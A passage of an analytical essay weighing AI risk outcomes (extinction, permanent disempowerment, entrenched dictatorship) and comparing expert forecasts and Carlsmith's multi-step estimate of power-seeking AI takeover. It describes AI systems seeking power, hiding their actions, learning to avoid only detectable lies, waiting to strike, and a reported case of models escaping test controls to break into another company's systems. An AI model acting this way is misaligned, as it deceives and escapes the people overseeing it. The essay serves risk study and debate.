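Centralisation therefore makes a takeover less likely mainly if the project would stop when it should, but it makes entrenched rule easier either way. Countries could also try to stop dangerous development without centralising it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect catastrophe by default and count authoritarian lock-in among the main dangers, along with loss of control, misuse and war. They want governments to build the capacity to halt dangerous AI work and to prepare for international agreements. If several countries inspected one another's data centres, they could all enforce a halt without any of them having to own the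 only superintelligence.

### Which outcome would be worst?

Whether to accept more of one danger in return for less of another also depends on how bad each would be.

| Outcome | Deaths | Duration | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone | Permanent | None |
| Permanent disempowerment | From none to billions | Permanent by definition | None by definition |
| Controlled society | From few to tens of millions, judging by past dictatorships | Decades, possibly centuries | Fair if free countries remain, poor under a world regime |
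| Degraded society | Few at first, perhaps many after a shock | Until people regain what they lost | Good early on, worse as skills and alternatives disappear |

If only people alive today count morally, extinction would be the worst outcome, because it would kill about 8 billion people. A murderous dictatorship would be second worst. Comfortable disempowerment might be the mildest outcome, especially if AI cured diseases.

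The ranking changes if future people count as much as people alive today. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that on many theories of value, even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. If 800 billion people would otherwise live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 8 billion lives, as many as are alive now. On this view, permanent tyranny could be almost as bad as extinction, but a forty-year dictatorship would be far less serious than either.

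Someone who cares most about preventing suffering might prefer painless extinction to an endless, cruel regime. People who value self-government above all would consider life under a permanent ruler a disaster, however kind the ruler was, and might care little whether the ruler was a person or a machine.

Others think it matters a great deal. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AI will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people, although future training for economic tasks could make them less so.

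But whoever seizes the world is unlikely to be a typical human or AI. In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one comment noted that people know much less about AI values than about human values. Suppose humans' scores for moral character average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AIs' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and only those scoring below −2 seize power. The humans who seized power would average about −2.4, and the AIs about −3.6. So even if AIs were better than humans on average, the AIs that seized power could be worse than the humans who did.

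### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now. In 2023 the editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If Kasirzadeh is right that present harms may be early stages of an existential catastrophe, such a distraction would be doubly harmful.

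One version of the criticism is that doomsday talk increases hype and investment, which then crowd out work on current problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. For example, ChatGPT's success may have attracted the investment, and fears of extinction may have followed from that.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading that AI threatens humanity's existence makes people less worried about its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 British people in the second. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about this threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real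 headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

The warnings made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the warnings changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
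|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, some would probably appear to succeed by chance. After they corrected for this, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in the second study, the only result that suggests distraction, narrowly missed significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051). It didn't reappear in the third study, where the reported *p*-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. Participants in every group of the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

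This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. But participants could rate every danger highly, while legislators and foundations have limited time and money and may have to choose between dangers that worry them equally. The experiments also don't measure the effect of years of news coverage, or of lobbyists who prefer rules about distant dangers to rules about their current products. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the findings leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

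Warnings of extinction may also be a less effective way for campaigners to raise concern about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, raise more concern. Their study doesn't show what policymakers do. Researchers could learn more about that by checking parliamentary and regulatory records to see whether hearings, staff and money for present harms fell when attention to extinction rose.

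## Which outcome do forecasters think likelier?

Experts in a large forecasting panel think that, if AI progresses rapidly, two more of the world's biggest democracies are much more likely to turn authoritarian by 2040 than AI is to kill a tenth of humanity by then. Nobody asked them how likely a permanent dictatorship or an AI takeover that kills hardly anyone would be. Other groups have given much higher and much lower figures, often for quite different questions.

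### Mass death and failing democracies

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question concerned a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive (over 800 million today) within five years. The experts considered two scenarios for progress up to 2030: a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical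 tasks.

The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

Each of these figures assumes a scenario, so none is a forecast of what will happen. If middling progress carries a middling risk, the overall chance by 2100 is between 2% and 10%. The panel's first survey does little to narrow that range. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, but the question asked them to predict what panellists would later conclude, not how likely rapid progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed this out in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

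Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether AI would ever kill so many people. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system for safety reasons.

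The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, would rate as authoritarian in 2040. At present it rates two that way, China and Russia, and the median expert expected about the same number when the question specified nothing about AI. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a chance of roughly 25% that the number would reach four or more, and 5% that it would reach five or more. The other eight economies are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada, so a count of four would normally mean that two of these had stopped being democracies. (An authoritarian country could also grow into the top ten.)

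That figure is high for such an extreme change, since "authoritarian" is the lowest of the index's four categories. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian countries argued that AI improves the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. On the same assumption of rapid progress, the median expert gave the mass-death catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2050, so the chance by 2040 must lie between the two. The loss of two large democracies is therefore at least five times as likely as the catastrophe in these forecasts.

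Forecasters think smaller disasters are more likely than either outcome. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

### Will people become more capable or less?

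A good forecasting question about a degraded society is harder to write, because no single event marks its arrival. The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, came closest by asking how AI would affect people in the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

About 73% of experts and 70% of superforecasters thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. Among experts, 58% expected people to get better at making difficult decisions, while the public was almost evenly split, with 37% expecting people to get better and 39% expecting them to get worse. Most people in every group expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships (68% of experts, 67% of the public and 51% of superforecasters).

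So most experts don't expect AI to weaken people's judgement. But these percentages are shares of respondents, so they don't show how likely each respondent thought a serious decline was. Someone who expects better decisions on balance could still think there's a 20% chance of much worse ones.

The answer also depends on whether "better at solving problems" means with AI's help or without it. The Turkish students did better in practice with a chatbot but worse in the exam without it, so their results could support either answer. None of these questions covered bargaining power or whether people could still overrule the systems they relied on.

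### Why the Delphi study's figures are so high

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds so they can reconsider. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts in AI risk from 37 countries. The experts rated 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years.

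Assuming governments and companies took no further AI-specific precautions, the experts gave dangerous capabilities an average 21.5% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. This category covers AI that can deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. The experts gave power centralisation an 18.0% chance and misalignment about 17%. They thought 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results.

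LEAP's median expert gave 1% for 2030, even with rapid progress. The estimates differ mainly because the two surveys defined catastrophe differently. The Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths, about one eight-hundredth of LEAP's, or any of several other harms: financial losses of $100 billion, continental power cuts, authoritarian lock-in or a worldwide loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the severity scale, told the experts to choose the highest level reached by any of the ten types of harm, so a purely financial disaster could qualify.

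One participant complained that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their lost pay would reach the catastrophic level even if society as a whole were flourishing.

LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a fairer comparison because it also counts events that cause $100 billion of damage. Experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, which is similar to many of the Delphi figures, so the difference in definitions clearly explains much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. The groups aren't necessarily equally worried, though, because LEAP's event needs only 50 deaths and can have any AI-related cause, while each Delphi figure covers a single risk.

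The method of averaging probably explains some of the remaining difference. LEAP reports medians, while the Delphi study reports means, which a few very high estimates can raise a lot. If nine experts say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%.

The choice of experts may also have affected the ratings. Many had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these experts may be more worried than AI experts in general, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They chose specialists because generalists would struggle to distinguish 24 technical risks.

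The Delphi percentages can't simply be combined either. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, at least one would do so 85% of the time. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the experts didn't estimate a joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. For example, one cyberattack might make ten supposedly separate risks come true.

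### Power centralisation and loss of human agency

The Delphi study is still useful for comparing dangers because the experts rated all of them on one scale. They rated neither dangerous AI capabilities nor power centralisation clearly higher, as the 95% ranges mostly overlap (roughly 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 25% for power centralisation). When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, the figures fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities, 11% for power centralisation and 9% for misalignment.

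Power centralisation is also a much broader category than a controlled society. The definition covers any concentration of power and resources that distributes benefits unfairly and increases inequality. One participant justified a high rating by noting that ten companies, most of them AI companies, made up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. That concentration is worrying, but a government with working competition laws could still break those companies up.

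Loss of human agency is the category closest to a degraded society. It includes people handing important decisions to AI, feeling disempowered and losing mental ability. Saeri and colleagues report that, with practical precautions, all 24 risks still had more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but only five had more than a 10% chance. Loss of human agency was not one of the five, so its estimated chance is between 5% and 10%. One participant chose 10% without precautions and 5% with them, and cited gradual disempowerment as the reason. Another feared that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they couldn't just turn them off and find out what was wrong.

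One would expect a lower rating than for weapons even if the long-term danger were greater, because five years is a short time for a society to lose its skills, and Saeri and colleagues admit that their thresholds suit security disasters better than gradual social changes. When everybody, regardless of expertise, could choose three of the 24 risks as their main worries, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth for severity.

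### Sceptics and worried experts compared

Some of the widest disagreements about AI risk shrink when forecasters are asked a different question. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, suggested by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

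The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Afterwards each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but hardly anyone had changed their mind. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The participants also estimated the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years. Severe harm could mean extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

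The gap narrowed from about 20 percentage points to 10, and the ratio fell from about 170:1 to 1.3:1. The new question had a longer horizon and a wider range of outcomes, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. The horizon probably mattered a good deal, because the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

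The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would then become far more capable than people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond and whether killing everyone would remain difficult. The last disagreement is over the argument from human resilience, which is part of why forecasters who agree that powerful AI is coming differ on the risk of extinction. A sceptic who finds the argument convincing can give a tiny chance of extinction this century and still expect AI to do enormous harm eventually.

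The groups also began from different precedents. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants noted that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

One reader of the institute's summary suggested that people who predict a break with history need long arguments because they have to explain the break, while their opponents can just point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for their length, and that it is a bad sign when they fail to persuade forecasters with good records. The second reader gives a fair reason to be less confident in such predictions, but precedent is a weak guide to a technology that nobody has built before.

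### What people on a podcast disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached similar conclusions without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI from the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features many prominent researchers and executives. The models broke each argument into premises and classified each premise as a current fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

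Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments by different speakers about existential risk and looked for the premises where they first conflicted. On average, 40% of these root conflicts were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values, although current facts made up 39% of the premises.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI would advance gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that no one could keep a self-improving system safe forever, and that a single failure might leave no second chance. Both considered extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether people could recover from a serious failure. Sceptics such as Marcus and people who fear a takeover disagree about this too.

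Arguments about AI companionship were different, with conflicts over values making up 33% of them, though this part of the sample was small. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, for example, didn't dispute that a chatbot could reduce loneliness, but still thought real human contact was preferable. Such conflicts make it hard to assign a probability to a degraded society, because two people could agree on how citizens will live in 2050, including how many will confide mainly in machines, and still disagree on whether society has degraded.

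Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and they may not give their real reasons. Still, the analysis is consistent with the institute's project, in which participants had two months to raise any hidden disagreement about values.

### The estimates of September 2026

Many people first heard experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI in September 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Hubinger also said that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. The estimate concerned future systems, and Hubinger considered current risks low, as Maxwell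 reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026).

Paul Christiano, who described AI catastrophe as a "whimper" in 2019, joined OpenAI's board the same week. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. He expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment, and wrote that most people could die as a result. Some people would still survive, so someone could accept both Christiano's warning and Marcus's view of extinction.

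Axios repeated several older estimates of different outcomes. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could presumably include a dictatorship.

Critics objected to giving any number. Gold (2026) complains in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public takes Hubinger's 10% for an expert estimate, although no established field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Axios suggested that inside a lab such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But even without a number, people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and "more than 10%" at least makes it clear that Hubinger considers the danger far greater than one in a million.

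Recent incidents influenced these warnings but don't establish a probability. Coxon mentioned one from July, in which OpenAI models escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who regards such events as security failures that better practices could reduce. Coxon and Dinaburg may both be right, because an ordinary security failure can also show what a more capable system might do.

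Surveys of AI researchers are less self-selected than statements by a few prominent people. The median respondent to a large 2023 survey gave about a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction, according to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). Answers to such questions vary with the wording. Katja Grace, who leads the project, ran another survey in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 5% estimate therefore predates most of the advances that prompted the warnings of 2026.

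### Which figures can be compared?

| Event | What counts | Horizon | Condition | Respondents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | LEAP experts, median | 2% |
| AI catastrophe | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | LEAP experts, median | 10% |
| Democratic backsliding | Four or more of the ten largest economies rated authoritarian | 2040 | Rapid progress to 2030 | LEAP experts, median | About 25% |
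| Smaller AI disaster | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | None | LEAP experts, median | 62% |
| Harm from dangerous capabilities | Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar | 2030 | No new precautions | Delphi experts, mean | 21.5% |
| Harm from power centralisation | Same | 2030 | No new precautions | Delphi experts, mean | 18% |
| Harm from loss of human agency | Same | 2030 | Practical precautions | Delphi experts, mean | 5–10% |
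| AI existential catastrophe | Extinction or collapse of civilisation | 2100 | None | Sceptics / concerned group, medians | 0.12% / 20% |
| Severe harm from AI | Extinction, major fall in population or very low well-being | 1,000 years | None | Sceptics / concerned group, medians | 30% / 40% |
| Extinction by AI | Everyone dies | 2036 | None | Evan Hubinger | Over 10% |
| Extremely bad outcome | Extinction or something comparably bad | Long run | Human-level AI exists | AI researchers, median | About 5% |

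LEAP's rows are easy to compare because its experts answered the same question about slow and rapid AI progress. The difference between 2% and 10% therefore reflects how much they think the pace matters.

Some other forecasts can be compared because one event includes another. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 above 10%, so he must put the chance that it kills more than 10% of people by then at least as high. LEAP's median expert gives that milder catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050, at most half of Hubinger's figure. Different expectations about timing can't explain the whole gap, because the 5% assumes rapid progress, with AI matching the best humans by 2030.

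For the same reason, the Delphi study doesn't contradict LEAP. An event that killed 800 million people would count as catastrophic in both, but a $100 billion fraud would count only in the Delphi study. The Delphi study's 18% for power centralisation and LEAP's 10% for mass death don't show that tyranny is the more likely danger, because the two figures cover different severities and dates and come from different experts.

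No row gives the chance of an AI takeover in which most people survive. The thousand-year question leaves out much of that chance, because people who had permanently lost power might still be numerous and content. In LEAP's question about mass death, a takeover that killed only 1% of people wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

The 25% for democratic backsliding also covers cases that AI didn't cause and cases where voters or reformers restore democracy ten years later. If one in five of these cases proved irreversible, the chance of permanent authoritarian rule in two large countries would be about 5%, the same as the chance of the mass-death catastrophe by 2050. If one in fifty did, it would be 0.5%. A permanent tyranny over the whole world would be less likely still, since most of the ten largest economies could remain democracies even if this backsliding happened. Caplan's 5% for a world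 government that stays totalitarian for a thousand years is a more direct estimate of that risk, but it is one economist's guess, and he allowed a thousand years for such a government to appear.

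## How is a probability of AI catastrophe built up, and where does human resilience enter?

One way to estimate the chance of AI catastrophe is to break the catastrophe into steps, judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. Unlike a single overall figure, this shows how much of the estimate depends on people being hard to defeat.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, built up a probability for one route to disaster. In this scenario, AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and humanity permanently loses control by 2070. He considered AI that can make and carry out plans, understands what it would gain from power over people, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion.

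Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column gives the median answers of superforecasters who reviewed the argument for the company Good Judgment in 2023.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
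| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's total was therefore about 5%, and he thought he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Someone who thinks AI progress since 2021 has shown the first two premises to be true would get 9.9% from his other four numbers, without changing the estimate of how well people would resist.

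He asked readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. His lowest and highest plausible figures for each premise gave an overall probability of about 1% and about 40%, respectively, and even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### What the fifth premise asks of people

Human resilience matters most at the fifth premise. If the chance that power-seeking AI goes on to disempower nearly everyone is 10% instead of 40%, Carlsmith's total falls to 1.3%. If it is 80%, the total rises to 10.3%. Even at 100%, which assumes human resistance always fails, the total would be only 12.8%, because on his estimates at least one of the first four premises is probably false.

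The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. They differed from him most on the fifth, where their figure was an eighth of his. Specialists who reviewed the report disagreed with each other even more. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the fifth premise 0.5%, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave it 95%.

The premise is about resisting an opponent and recovering from it. It doesn't require anyone to die, so it could still be true if a million people lived undisturbed in remote valleys while AI systems ran everything else. Marcus's points about genes and geography therefore hardly affect Carlsmith's 5%, but his point about resourcefulness does affect it.

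Carlsmith had several reasons to think people might well regain control. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be terrible but far from enough to end human government. A hostile AI would need computers, money and factories, and would have to hide what it was doing with them. People would also respond to early failures by recalling products or banning whole types of system. Several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, and the world has largely avoided human cloning.

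Early warnings do not always lead to enough action, however. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the planet is still warming. Carlsmith also worried that warnings might become rarer as AI improved, because a more capable system can better judge which attempts people would catch. Punishing a model for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. And if hostile systems waited for a good moment to act, as Karnofsky expects, people would face many failures at once and have little time to learn from any of them.

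### Do long chains make disaster look too unlikely?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump had to pass and assigned each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1.6%. Yudkowsky used this in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* as an example of how such lists go wrong. By then Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets put his chance of passing the other two at 74%, while Silver's method implied 25%.

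According to Yudkowsky, people who multiply the probabilities of successive stages often fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time they reached the later ones. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid very high probabilities for fear of seeming overconfident. That last habit alone can roughly halve an estimate. If the right probability for each of six stages is 90% and a cautious forecaster says 80%, the combined probability falls from 53% to 26%.

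The failure to learn from earlier stages matters especially for resilience. Suppose society is equally likely to be good or bad at handling AI. A good society has a 40% chance of suffering a trillion dollars of damage and, if it does, a 10% chance of losing control. For a bad one, the chances are 90% and 70%. The averages are 65% and 40%, which match Carlsmith's figures for the fourth and fifth premises. Multiplying them gives 26%, but the true chance of both happening is 33.5%. This is because a society that suffers the damage is more likely to be a bad one, so its chance of then losing control is about 52%, not 40%.

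Carlsmith meant his 40% to account for this. The example matters more to the argument that humanity usually copes with crises, because the fifth premise assumes a world that has just failed to cope with several.

Yudkowsky's advice never to reason in stages goes too far. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and one reader who had competed in a forecasting tournament replied that the best forecasters did it all the time. Another reader complained that calling the method a fallacy lets critics dismiss a calculation without finding the mistake in it. Trump's victory is also weak evidence by itself, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

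Carlsmith knew of the problem and tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. It gave 4.6%, almost the same as before, though he admitted that he had become used to thinking in six. The superforecasters' answers fit Yudkowsky's complaint better. Their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. (Medians needn't multiply neatly, so some of that gap may have nothing to do with bias.)

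### One chain or many routes?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of the three-premise version, which multiply to 77%, and thought even that was probably too low. He has argued elsewhere that survival, rather than disaster, requires many things to go right. For example, researchers must solve alignment in time, the organisation that builds the AI must recognise a real solution, and governments and rivals must not spoil it.

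Such a list can also mislead because its items may be correlated. If survival requires ten things and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all ten is 11% if they are independent but 80% if they always succeed or fail together. Soares accepts that they are correlated, since a civilisation competent enough to solve one of these problems would probably solve others. He is pessimistic because he doubts that humanity is that competent, and he cites the American government's response to Covid as evidence. His estimate therefore depends less on the number of routes to disaster than it first appears.

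How much human resilience helps depends a good deal on what a superintelligence could invent. In one of Soares's examples, an AI designs microscopic machines that spread unnoticed until they are in everyone's blood, then kill everyone at once. That would be a pure common-cause failure, and living far apart would not protect people. Carlsmith replied that it is harder to describe how an AI could conquer humanity without such machines, engineered diseases or almost unlimited hacking. He also pointed out that technologies often improve gradually. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and years passed before one could cross the Atlantic.

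Soares thinks a lack of intelligence is the main obstacle to building such machines, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could go from design to use very quickly. If he is right, a 95% probability of human defeat is reasonable. But nobody has built anything like them, and someone who thinks they would take years of visible laboratory work has good reason to choose a much lower figure.

Carlsmith agrees that there are other routes, and describes his 5% as a lower bound for catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise. If three further routes each had an independent 3% chance, the total would rise from 5% to 13%. But they wouldn't be independent, because nearly all of them depend on powerful AI existing. Closing one route can also make another more likely, as *It's 2030 and we fucked up.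 How did it happen?* (2026) notes about restricting the best models to governments and trusted parties.

Some critics have the opposite complaint, that detailed stories make disaster seem too likely. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The group with the more detailed story gave higher probabilities, which can't be right, because whenever both events happen, the break in relations happens too.

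Carlsmith shared some of this doubt about his own argument. It seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of the future like this are generally wrong. He had also discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage gives some protection against being misled by a persuasive story, because every added detail lowers the total. It doesn't help if the story has already led people to overestimate each stage. Aryeh Englander, who was writing a dissertation on such calculations, suggested asking different experts about different steps as a partial remedy, in a comment under Marcus's 2023 essay. Economists could judge the incentives, and machine-learning researchers could judge the difficulty of alignment. The obvious experts for the fifth premise would be soldiers, security engineers and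 historians of conquest, few of whom have a reputation at stake in the debate about AI.

### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list the ways humanity could survive AI, then ask how likely it is that all of them fail. AI research might stall, or the world might ban it, before AI becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. If extremely powerful AI does appear, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that aimed to do so.

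The philosophers think each of these faces a serious problem. Companies are spending heavily to make sure that research doesn't stall. A ban needs every country to agree, although each would gain by carrying on. AI systems may compete with people for resources and object to human plans to control them. Oversight would have to be almost perfect for the next few thousand years, the period they are considering. Oversight with only a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years.

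If each of the four ways of surviving has a 50% chance of working once the others have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each it is one in 10,000, and at 10% each it is 66%. The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on the chance that each way fails, but by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. The philosophers still think it is hard to justify a total below 5%. Someone who is 80% confident that a stall or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI would also have to be 75% confident that either alignment or oversight would work if it were built, just to get down to 5%.

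The optimist can fairly reply that this assumes powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. When the critic Rory Svarc defended the prospects for alignment, Cappelen and colleagues answered that people may be unable to deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves, and that alignment would have to hold for thousands of years. The length of that period matters a lot, because over fifty years the same oversight system would have only a 5% chance of failing.

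One could add a fifth way of surviving, in which an AI tries to kill everyone but people are too scattered for it to reach them all. If this had a 50% chance of working after the other four had failed, it would appear to cut the probability of destruction from 6.25% to about 3.1%. But the philosophers count both a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of personal autonomy as destruction. Marcus and the RAND team would count a few hundred thousand plague survivors as human survival, but the philosophers would do so only if the population recovered and people remained free.

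In another respect this definition of survival is generous, because it counts humanity as having survived even if AI systems hold all political power, as long as people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Carlsmith would call that outcome disempowerment. His 5% and the philosophers' 6.25% cover different outcomes and very different lengths of time, even though the figures are similar.

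### Two routes to extinction

Neither calculation gives the chance of literal extinction, which Sienicki and Sienicki also treat as needing an analysis of its own. An AI might kill everyone on its way to power. Alternatively, it might take control while most people are still alive, and everyone might die later, for example because machines had taken over the farmland or altered the atmosphere. The total is:

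P(extinction) = P(direct killing) + P(AI control without direct killing) × P(extinction given such control)

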